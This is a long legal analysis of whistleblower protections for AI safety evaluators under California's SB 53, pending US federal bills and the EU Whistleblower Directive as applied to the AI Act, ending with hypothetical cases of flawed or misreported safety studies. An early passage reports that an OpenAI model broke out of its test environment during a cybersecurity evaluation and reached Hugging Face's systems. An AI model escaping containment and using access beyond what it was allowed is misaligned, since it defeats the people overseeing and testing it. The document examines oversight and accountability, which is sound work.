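The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of federal or state law. SB 53 forbids companies from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, so an engineer who sends evaluation logs to California's Attorney General to show that a company did this should be immune. An engineer who reports only a danger, and not a suspected violation, has no immunity under the act. The act also doesn't stop the company from firing the engineer in either case.

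The protections described above mostly don't cover an employee who honestly warns about a lawful but dangerous model. A developer that announces its model can carry out serious cyberattacks, then releases it with safeguards its own staff consider weak, has deceived neither its investors nor the government. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and told a government body. The contractor statute might have protected that employee.

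### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main proposal before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect such warnings directly. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 as S. 1792, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House version is H.R. 3460. Most of the bill's mechanisms come from existing law. Its list of recipients resembles the one in Sarbanes-Oxley, double back pay comes from Dodd-Frank, and the complaint procedure comes from a statute that protects airline workers.

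The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. The employer can be any business that pays them for work, whatever its size and whether or not it develops AI. The bill has no equivalent of SB 53's "covered employee", so a product engineer who comes across a bad test result would have the same rights as the head of the evaluation team.

Staff of outside evaluation groups would be only partly protected. Their own employer could not punish them for reporting to the government. But a developer that pays the group rather than the individual does not seem to be the evaluator's "employer" under the bill's definition, and nothing in the bill would stop the developer from ending the group's contract.

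The bill covers reports of two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise. An "AI violation" is either a violation of federal law related to AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

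The standard for security problems is lower, because the lapse only has to make theft possible. A researcher who thinks the company has badly assessed the security of its model weights would qualify more easily than one who thinks it has badly assessed the model's knowledge of biology.

The wording on danger covers a company's failure to respond to a danger, not the danger alone. If an evaluator discovers on Monday that a test missed a dangerous capability, tells her manager that afternoon and loses her job on Tuesday, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond to anything when she spoke. She could answer that running an inadequate test was itself the failure, or that she reasonably believed it was, and a court would probably be sympathetic. Still, protecting reports of the danger itself would avoid the argument, and SB 53 already protects such reports for catastrophic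 risks.

Under the bill, employees may report to the Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement agencies, and any member or committee of Congress. Including Congress resolves a doubt raised by SB 53, under which Congress may not count as a "federal authority". Inside the company, employees may report to a supervisor or to anyone they reasonably believe has the authority to investigate or act. The bill also protects people who help with an official investigation.

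An employee who faces retaliation first files a complaint with the Labor Department. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the employee did not cause the delay in bad faith, the employee can take the case to federal court and have a jury trial. The burdens of proof are much the same as under SB 53.

The bill gives employees up to six years to sue in court, but they must first file a complaint with the Labor Department. The bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint and instead adopts the procedure of the airline statute, which allows only 90 days. An employee who waits four months, thinking there are years left, might lose the claim entirely.

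The airline procedure also has the advantage that the department can order the employer to take the worker back while the case continues, if investigators find reasonable cause to believe the complaint. A court can do much the same with an injunction under SB 53.

An employee who wins gets reinstatement with full seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include legal costs. The bill offers no reward for tips, and it does not specify whether back pay includes company shares, which can make up much of an AI researcher's income.

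**Contracts.** No agreement or company policy could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the employee into arbitration first. Bullock and Arnold think courts might already refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but that the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even if the company would lose. A clear federal rule would make that threat much less credible.

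Trade secret law could still limit the bill's protection. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, and the existing immunity for disclosing trade secrets requires a suspected violation of law. A company could argue that someone who gave an agency confidential test logs as evidence of a danger that broke no law had acted unlawfully and so lost the bill's protection. Whether or not that argument would succeed, Congress could rule it out by extending the immunity to everything the bill allows people to report.

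Unlike SB 53, the bill does not require companies to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel or tell staff about their rights. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) concludes that the bill already does most of what a strong law should, and proposes five categories of amendments.

### How courts read "substantial and specific danger"

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have been interpreting it for decades. If Congress used the same words for AI, courts would probably follow their earlier decisions.

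The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, who was chief of the United States Park Police. In 2003 she told the Washington Post that accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The Interior Department fired her. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that handles most such cases, set out three factors:

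- how likely the harm is, since a danger that arises only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify
- when the harm may occur, since a near-term harm is more specific than a distant one
- the nature of the harm, meaning how bad the consequences would be

The first two factors concern whether the danger is specific, and the third concerns whether it is substantial. In 2011, the board that hears federal employees' cases ordered the department to reinstate Chambers.

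The 2008 decision also bears on scientific disagreement. The board had rejected her claim partly because staffing was a policy question on which reasonable people could differ. The court held that this was the wrong test for reports of danger, though it does apply to reports of gross mismanagement. By analogy, a developer couldn't defeat an evaluator's claim just by showing that its own reading of the scores was defensible. The evaluator would still need a reasonable belief, which courts judge from the viewpoint of a disinterested observer who knows what the employee knew or could easily have found out. An evaluator who didn't check whether a colleague had already rerun the test might not meet this standard.

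Not every safety gap qualifies. In *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), the same court denied protection to a prison psychologist who had complained that his prison camp lacked proper suicide-watch arrangements. The court considered the danger too speculative, although suicide is a known risk in prisons.

A flawed safety study is, if anything, a step further from harm than a missing suicide-watch room. The flaw only means that the company knows less than it thinks, and the model may be harmless anyway. To meet the test, a researcher would need to connect the study to harm that is likely to happen soon. For a biological evaluation, the strongest report would show that a better test puts the model over the danger threshold, that the company has released it or plans to on a known date, and that the safeguards don't block the relevant answers. It would also show what a user could do with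 those answers. Without the better test result, the report would be mostly speculation, because the flawed study leaves it uncertain whether the model is dangerous.

Likelihood is the hardest factor to apply. The chance that any given release leads to a biological attack may be very small, but the number of possible deaths is enormous, and the *Chambers* factors include no rule for weighing one against the other. A judge who multiplied the probability by the number of deaths would find many AI risks substantial, but one who first asked whether the harm was probable would dismiss most of them. The federal cases mostly concern physical hazards with known accident rates, such as traffic, and AI has few comparable statistics. Bullock and Arnold expect that fears of highly speculative future harms will probably not qualify.

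Reports about a release next week, or a model that staff already use, should be able to show that the danger is near. Warnings that today's alignment methods will fail on models several years from now will probably not qualify, even if they turn out to be correct.

The bill improves on the federal employees' standard in one respect, by covering dangers to national security as well as to public health and safety. A model that can break into computer systems may threaten military networks without putting anyone in immediate physical danger. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of victims.

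### Objections to the bill

The most serious objection is that a disgruntled employee could reveal trade secrets by presenting a complaint as a safety warning. Bullock and Arnold reply that the bill protects only reports made to officials or within the company, so it does not protect someone who takes secrets to a competitor. This is mostly right, but any of the 535 members of Congress could lawfully receive such a report, and the bill does not require members to keep it confidential. The Constitution also shields them from lawsuits over what they say in debate. Requiring agencies and congressional offices to protect trade secrets would answer the objection better.

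Others worry that the bill would burden a fast-moving industry. Bullock and Arnold reply that it would only require companies to refrain from retaliation. They note that even commentators who usually oppose AI regulation, including Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reacted favorably to California's whistleblower bill. Employers would still bear some burden, since they would sometimes have to defend ordinary dismissals under a demanding standard of proof, but listed companies have faced the same standard under Sarbanes-Oxley since 2002.

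The phrase "substantial and specific danger" is vague enough that neither employers nor employees can be sure what it protects. Supporters answer that it has a long history in federal law. That history shows courts can apply the standard, but an evaluator with a worrying benchmark score still can't predict from it whether she would win.

Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after Enron and Dodd-Frank after the 2008 financial crisis, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that it should not wait for an AI catastrophe before acting this time. Groups quoted in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, say that insiders have consistently been among the first to warn about the technologies they build, ahead of regulators.

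For flawed research, the most important objection to both the federal bill and SB 53 is that nobody is responsible for acting on a report about a lawful danger. Members of Congress can at least hold hearings and ask embarrassing questions, which may well be the most effective use of the federal bill as written.

### The defense-bill amendment

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, submitted nearly identical protections as an amendment, SA 6115, to the annual defense authorization bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defense bill as must-pass.

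They also write that the amendment strengthens the original by extending protection to contractors. This seems to be a mistake, because S. 1792 has covered current and former independent contractors since its introduction. At most, the amendment repeats that protection.

The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists many pages of amendments to the defense bill that the Senate "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that senators had filed them but not yet called them up for debate. Most such amendments go no further unless the bill's managers add them to an agreed package.

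### The Great American AI Act

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress), a draft of 2 June 2026 by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would create federal transparency duties and outside audits for frontier developers and block many state AI laws for three years. Section 113, on whistleblowers, copies much of Grassley's bill, including the Labor Department procedure, double back pay and the ban on forced arbitration. It also covers independent contractors.

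The draft differs in what people may report, because it defines an AI violation as a violation of federal law and leaves out both the danger clause and security vulnerabilities. Bullock calls the lack of effective whistleblower protection "a serious defect". He argues that the section adds little, because California and other states already protect employees who report violations of law. This is slightly too harsh, since the draft covers contractors, whom California's general statute leaves out. The draft would also create new federal duties, such as following a published safety framework, and employees could report violations of them.

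Besides reports of AI violations, the draft protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the federal employees' whistleblower law. One of those paragraphs covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so a researcher could argue that the draft protects such reports after all.

A weakness in the argument is that the federal law protects disclosures by government employees and applicants, so a company would say that a private engineer's warning is not a disclosure under that law. The sponsors don't seem to have intended the broader reading, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the section as protecting reports of a violation of federal AI law. But if the phrase never applies to private employees, it is hard to see what it is for. A court could go either way, and employees shouldn't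 have to guess whether they are protected when deciding whether to speak up.

### What would happen to state law

The draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development includes evaluating a model before release and deciding whether it meets safety or capability thresholds, so it covers most internal safety research. States could still enforce generally applicable laws and laws about what happens once a model is deployed.

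According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the act would turn the transparency, auditing and whistleblower rules in SB 53 and the New York and Illinois frontier laws into national standards, while preserving general labor and workplace protections. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the policy research group Future of Privacy Forum, finds that California and Illinois go further on whistleblowing because the draft requires neither a notice of rights nor an anonymous internal channel.

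No existing federal statute uses the words "specifically regulating", so how much state law would be preempted is open to dispute. Bullock expects courts to consider what a state law does as well as its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. On this approach, a state law would be preempted if its main function is to regulate development, or if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop models.

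SB 53's transparency chapter would almost certainly fail that test. Its whistleblower chapter might pass, because a company can comply by not punishing whistleblowers, without changing its models. But the sponsors list SB 53 without separating the two chapters, and a developer facing a retaliation suit would certainly argue that the whole act no longer applied. Even if the whistleblower chapter survived, employees would lose one of their best grounds for a report, the state ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

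New York's and Illinois's general whistleblower laws, which protect warnings about danger, would probably remain in force because they apply to every industry. Oddly, a safety evaluator in New York could then still be protected for reporting a dangerous model that broke no law, while one in San Francisco, where far more evaluators work, might not be.

Defenders of preemption can fairly point out that one federal regime would be easier to follow and that the federal government has far more expertise than any state. Bullock agrees with much of this. He calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, and says replacing the state frontier laws with equivalent federal ones would be a reasonable compromise. He opposes the draft as written because it would also block stronger state laws that legislatures might pass over the following three years. For whistleblowers,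 the federal protections would not be equivalent unless courts adopt the generous reading of section 113.

### The FRONTIER Act and the state of the bills

Bullock reported that Trahan's office had signaled it might fix the whistleblower section. On 23 July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the next version, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes it as part of the same broader framework. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the bill keeps preemption but gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations of the new rules. If that is right, the bill is worse for safety researchers than the June draft, because they could lose state protections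 and get nothing in return.

In late August, Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI models after the Hugging Face incident, Kelley reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* (2025), shows no action on the House version of Grassley's bill after its introduction.

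None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The table gives the latest month for which each one's status is clear.

| Proposal | Contractors covered | Lawful dangers covered | Effect on state AI laws | Latest clear status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792, H.R. 3460) | Yes | Yes | No preemption clause | Proposal (August 2026) |
| Defense-bill amendment (SA 6115) | Yes | Yes | Not part of the whistleblower proposal | Submitted (June 2026), still a proposal in August |
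| Great American AI Act draft | Yes | Doubtful | Blocks laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft (June 2026), partly succeeded by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | No whistleblower route, according to ARI | No whistleblower route, according to ARI | Preempts state safeguards, according to ARI | In House committee (August 2026) |

The defense bill is the most likely to pass soon. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026) describes it as almost done. If the final version leaves out Grassley's amendment, supporters will probably have to start again in the new Congress in January.

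## European Union law: reporting a breach of the AI Act

In the European Union, a poor safety study can be illegal even if the company deceives nobody, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them to a certain standard. An employee who reports such a study is reporting a breach of the law and doesn't have to show that anyone is in danger. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the Whistleblower Directive, requires member states to protect people from retaliation when they report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, public health and data protection.

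### How the Directive came to cover the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them. It took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date.

Before August, employees could rely on the Directive only if their report also concerned an area it already covered. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argues that the AI Act is a product safety law, so the Directive covered it all along. That argument could still help someone whose employer punished them for a report made before August.

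In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*, the changes came into force on 27 July, six days before Article 87 began to apply. They did not change Article 87, which has no edits in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus delayed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. But the official text from the Council of the European Union (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026, and the delay does not apply to the duties on general-purpose models.

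### What counts as a breach

The Directive defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful under the EU rules it covers, or that defeats "the object or the purpose" of those rules. The second part of the definition is useful against tests that a company runs only for show. Suppose a developer hires people to attack its model, as the AI Act requires, but gives them only two days and an early version much weaker than the one it will sell. Even if the company said it had done the required testing, an employee could argue that it had defeated the purpose of the requirement.

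The company might reply that Article 87 mentions only "infringements", which could mean literal violations. This argument is probably weak, because Article 87 makes the Directive apply, which has its own definition of a breach.

An employee may report a reasonable suspicion, including that a breach is "very likely to occur" or that someone is trying to conceal one. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. Someone who misreads a detail of the AI Act can therefore still be protected, though probably not someone who only thinks the company should not build such models.

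### The duties that a flawed study can breach

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act sets no minimum number of victims for such harm. It presumes that a model is powerful enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

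**Evaluation.** Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to document their attempts to make the models misbehave. A test far below that standard seems to breach the Act even if everyone at the company believed the test was sound. The duty to evaluate has no good-faith exemption, unlike SB 53's ban on misleading statements, though fines require intent or negligence.

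Nobody has settled what the state of the art is for, say, a test of biological weapons knowledge. The best available guide is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR. A METR document (2025) on safety frameworks under the Code lists the qualities expected of an evaluation, including validity, reproducibility and appropriate safety margins. An evaluator who can show that a result failed to reproduce has a much better case than one who would only have designed the test differently.

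A developer may legally depart from the Code if it shows that it complies with the Act in another way. The Code also allows some tests during development that need not meet its full evaluation standards, but signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they place the model on the market, and again in certain circumstances afterwards. Before calling a test inadequate, an employee should check whether it was a development test or part of a full risk assessment.

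**Risk assessment and mitigation.** Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. A company can breach this duty even if its tests are sound, for instance by assuming without evidence that its safeguards will block dangerous answers. Signatories of the Code must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out manipulation, so a researcher who finds a serious flaw in a manipulation study may have a stronger case in Europe.

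The Act requires developers to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to someone's health, and serious damage to property or the environment. A company could breach this duty if a bad internal investigation wrongly cleared its model and the company therefore reported nothing. A dangerous result in a laboratory test isn't a serious incident by itself, but under the Code a near miss can oblige a signatory to reassess its safety framework.

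Developers must keep technical documentation of their testing and its results, and give it to the AI Office on request. The Commission can fine a company that supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is far more than the maximum under SB 53. Supplying such information is probably the easiest breach to prove, because an evaluator who knows that colleagues deleted failed runs from a file before sending it to the AI Office does not need to argue about whether the testing met the state of the art.

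The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models contain nothing like SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a false claim in a system card does not automatically breach the Act. It might breach consumer protection law, which the Directive also covers, or the AI Act's duty to give businesses that build on a model a good understanding of its capabilities and limits.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a flawed study of one of those models may not be a breach before then.

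### Who is protected

The Directive protects anyone who learned of a breach through work. This includes employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also covers former staff, and job applicants who learned of the breach during recruitment. For example, a candidate could report hearing in an interview that the company skips its biological tests when a launch is running late.

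The protection also covers colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, and people who help a whistleblower in a work-related context. Helpers must be individuals, so a support organisation that advises a whistleblower does not qualify, as Koivula and Koch point out in a guide to the Directive on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

The Directive also protects companies that a whistleblower owns or works for, and it treats cancelling a contract as a possible form of retaliation. If a developer drops an outside testing firm because one of the firm's evaluators went to the authorities, the firm itself should have a claim. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers outside evaluators this protection.

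### Where to report

Every company with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel that keeps the reporter's identity confidential. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days, have an impartial person follow it up, and give feedback within a further three months. Impartiality may be hard to achieve when the report disputes a safety study, because the people who understand the test often designed it.

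Employees may go straight to a national authority without reporting internally first. The authority normally has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. Member states must encourage internal reporting only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the employee sees no risk of retaliation.

Measure 8.3 of the Code of Practice calls for signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples, including some about how they treat staff who raise concerns. One is to tell workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and make it easy to find, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) notes in its assessment of AI companies. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, mentions letting staff challenge decisions, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, mentions giving staff enough independence to assess risks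 without bias. Another example is not retaliating against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks. Because these are only examples, a company could follow some and ignore others, and an employee could not sue over them. The Code does not change any duties under the Directive.

### Going public

The Directive protects people who go to the press or post online in three situations:

- they have already reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline for feedback
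- they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage
- they have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence

Koivula and Koch write that an earlier internal report can be enough for the first situation. The text of the Directive is stricter and requires a report to an authority, whether or not the employee reported to the company first.

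An evaluator who finds a serious flaw three weeks before a launch can't wait three months for an answer. To justify publishing the result online, she would have to rely on imminent danger. Her case would be strongest if the company planned to release the model's weights, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. If customers could reach the model only through the company's servers, publishing would be a considerable risk, because the company could argue that the damage was not irreversible while it could still withdraw the model.

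### Retaliation and confidentiality

The Directive bans retaliation such as dismissal, as well as threats and attempts to retaliate. Its examples of retaliation include withheld promotions, poor performance reviews, harm to someone's reputation on social media, blacklisting across an industry and psychiatric referrals.

A worker who goes to court has to show only that she made a report and then suffered some harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had "duly justified grounds". Under SB 53, the employee must first show that her report contributed to the dismissal. This difference could decide a case in which a company lays off half its evaluation team, including the one person who complained.

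Whistleblowers are entitled to full compensation and, where appropriate, to interim measures while the case continues, though national law sets the details. The Directive provides no reward for tips. Employees can't waive their rights, even in an arbitration agreement.

The Directive also protects people who break a confidentiality agreement or disclose a trade secret, if they reasonably believed this was necessary to reveal a breach. This should protect an evaluator who sends the AI Office the logs of the disputed test, but probably not one who sends the model's weights or its entire training code, because an official could understand the complaint without them.

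Whistleblowers aren't liable for how they obtained the information unless they committed a separate crime, such as breaking into a colleague's account. The Directive does not override the rules on classified information or lawyers' confidentiality. This could limit reports about AI safety tests concerning nuclear weapons that a company designed with a government, or about studies that it discussed with its lawyers. Member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

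### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened its own whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). People can use it if they have a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models or of AI systems that the office supervises. They may write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous, and a secure inbox lets officials ask them questions.

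The deadlines are similar to those for national authorities. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 whether it is competent to handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

The tool accepts a wider range of reports than the law protects, because the Commission also invites reports of "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Someone who uses it to report a dangerous but lawful model will get confidentiality, but may have no claim under the Directive if the company finds out and fires them.

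AIWI considers the confidentiality rules strong. Only three staff members receive reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying details with others. AIWI advised the office on these policies, so it is not neutral, and it acknowledges that it can't verify how they work in practice.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page gives no figures on the tool's use, and the Commission does not seem to have published any elsewhere by early December 2026. The Directive requires member states to provide yearly statistics on reports to national authorities, where they have them, but does not require the AI Office to do so for the reports it receives.

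The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies under the same conditions as people who report to national authorities. Koivula and Koch therefore seem too cautious in thinking that reporting through a national authority would probably give the strongest protection. Only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, so a national authority would probably have to pass the report on to it.

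Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to act on what it learns. It can demand test records and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts appointed by the Commission. The Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it for refusing. No American recipient of a whistleblower report has comparable powers over a flawed study.

The Commission may ask a company to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the company's EU representative, but the provision granting this power oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate. The Commission would probably have to threaten a fine to get a bad evaluation redone. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", so a whistleblower's report may at first lead only to a private conversation with the company.

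### Staff in California

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A San Francisco developer that sells in Europe can therefore breach the Act through testing done entirely in California.

The developer's Californian staff are much less well protected. They may use the AI Office's tool, but AIWI says they won't receive EU protection from retaliation. Koivula and Koch think protection depends on whether EU law governs the working relationship, not on citizenship. In their view, it covers someone who works in the EU under a foreign contract and someone who works elsewhere under an EU contract. The Directive has no explicit rule on this. A Californian with an ordinary American contract would almost certainly have to sue in California, where a court would have little reason to apply Irish or French employment law.

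American law probably doesn't fill the gap. SB 53 doesn't list the AI Office as a recipient of reports. Section 1102.5 protects reports of violations of local, state or federal law, so a breach of the AI Act alone would not count. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers reports to American officials, so an engineer who sent evaluation logs to Brussels could face a lawsuit as well as dismissal.

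If the same facts suggest that the company made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, the engineer would be safer taking them to California's Attorney General first. AIWI adds that an engineer with evidence that the company misled shareholders may also have protection through the SEC. Anonymity is the main protection for everyone else in California.

This is a serious limitation because much frontier safety research happens in California. Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU and rely on British law. An evaluator in a Dublin office is in a far better position and may even report on tests run by the American parent company, since the Directive covers breaches at organisations that the reporter deals with through work.

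### Differences between member states

A directive does not bind private employers directly, so employees depend on the national laws that implement it. Every member state had passed such a law by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch, but a 2024 Commission report found that several needed to improve, including on which breaches they covered and on protection from retaliation. Member states also differ on whether authorities must follow up anonymous reports and on when people may go public.

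Some national whistleblower laws may not yet mention the AI Act, so a company could argue that they do not protect reports of breaches of the Act. The employee would have a good answer. Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies in every member state without national legislation, and courts must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as they can. But she might have to litigate for years to establish this.

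Other countries go further than the Directive. Irish law also protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, and French law protects reports of a threat to the public interest, so employees there may not need to identify a breach. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that AI whistleblower laws also protect warnings of danger, whatever the cause. However, the Irish act excludes wrongdoing that the worker is employed to detect, unless it involves an act or omission by the employer. A safety evaluator in Dublin should therefore report that the company ran a weak test or ignored the result, and not only that the model is dangerous.

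### Models that are not on the EU market

The AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a company places a model on the market. On its own, this exclusion would exempt most internal safety research, since companies do much of it before release. But Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the company must document how it tested the model. A bad test is therefore probably not a breach while the model stays in the laboratory, but probably becomes one if the company relies on it to release the model in Europe.

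The employee can report before the model is released, because the Directive covers breaches that are very likely to occur. A European launch date and evidence that the company intends to rely on the flawed test should be enough. Protection is much less certain if the company has not decided whether to release the model or still plans to repeat the test.

Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether employees could report risks that arise solely from a company's internal use of a model. According to recital 97 of the AI Act, a model does not count as placed on the market if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write much of the code for its commercial products might struggle to meet these conditions. But recitals only guide interpretation, and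 no court appears to have ruled on this question.

A developer could also sell a model in the United States but not in Europe, in which case the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models would not apply. A pathogen made with the model's help could still reach Europe. An employee in Dublin who found a flaw in the model's biological tests would have to rely on Ireland's broader protection for warnings about danger.

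## Six flawed safety studies tested against the three bodies of law

Whether the law protects someone who reports a flawed safety study depends largely on how the study went wrong. It can be:

- fabricated, if someone invents a result or a check that never took place
- selectively reported, if the results are real but the company publishes only the reassuring ones
- suppressed, if the company keeps a whole finding to itself
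- careless, if the work falls below what competent evaluators would do and the people responsible should have noticed
- honestly mistaken, if the work was reasonable at the time and the conclusion is wrong anyway
- never done, if the company skipped a study that it needed

Unlike carelessness and honest mistakes, fabrication, selective reporting and suppression require someone who knows the truth. US federal policy on research misconduct similarly covers fabrication and falsification but excludes honest error and differences of opinion.

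Some flaws are hard to classify from outside. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the federal bill, lists things an outside evaluator might witness, including a test whose structure predictably understates what a model can do. The designer may have been careless or may have wanted a low score, and often only internal messages would show which. A flaw can also change category, because an honest mistake becomes suppression once an evaluator has explained it to her managers and they decide to keep it quiet.

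The six cases below are hypothetical. In each, a large frontier developer in San Francisco sells its models in Europe, has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and holds federal contracts. It has private investors but no listed shares. In the first five cases, an evaluator on its safety team, who is a covered employee under SB 53, finds the flaw. Because Californian staff have little protection under EU law, the EU answers apply to a colleague in the Dublin office who finds the same flaw.

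### Case 1: the published report omits the bad runs

According to the company's system card, its new model gives novices no meaningful help in making a known pathogen. Staff ran the test ten times, but the card omits the three runs in which testers gave the model better tools and it crossed the danger threshold.

This is the easiest case under California law. The card is misleading about catastrophic risk, and the company can hardly claim good faith when it had the results. The card probably breaks a second rule, since a large developer must summarize the results of the risk assessments it carries out under its framework. If the company redacted the three runs, SB 53 required it to describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely could. The company's best defense is that the three runs were exploratory and used tools no customer would have. Even if that defense succeeds, the evaluator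 needed only reasonable cause to believe the card was misleading.

Any employee could report this violation to the Attorney General. The evaluator could also report the danger if the company has released the model or is about to. If the company fires her, she can sue and ask for an injunction.

Investors would probably care about the three runs, so she might have a securities claim under existing federal law, but only if she writes to the SEC before the company retaliates. The law on federal contractors may also protect her if she reports the danger to an inspector general or a member of Congress.

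The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect her more clearly, because the company knew of a danger and released the model anyway. She would need to describe her report as a warning of danger or of federal fraud. Gitau and colleagues point out that the bill does not cover violations of state law, so a report alleging only that the company had broken SB 53 would not qualify.

In the EU, omitting the runs from the public card doesn't automatically breach the AI Act. But signatories of the Code also give the AI Office a report on each model's risks, and if that report omits the same runs, the company has given a regulator misleading information. The Dublin colleague could report this directly to the AI Office. If the company dismissed him in retaliation, his remedies could include reinstatement and full back pay, according to Koivula and Koch.

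### Case 2: a weak test that everyone believed in

The company tests how well a model can carry out cyberattacks without human help, finds little ability and publishes the result. Everyone involved thinks the test was sound. A month after the release, a newly hired evaluator realizes that the testers gave the model poor tools and that better ones would probably have produced a much higher score.

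In California, the good-faith exemption probably covers the published statement, but it doesn't excuse a failure to comply with the framework. If a company promises in its framework to test models with the best tools available to attackers, an honest but weak test breaks the law. The same test probably doesn't break the law if the company promises only "appropriate" testing, so companies have a reason to write vague frameworks.

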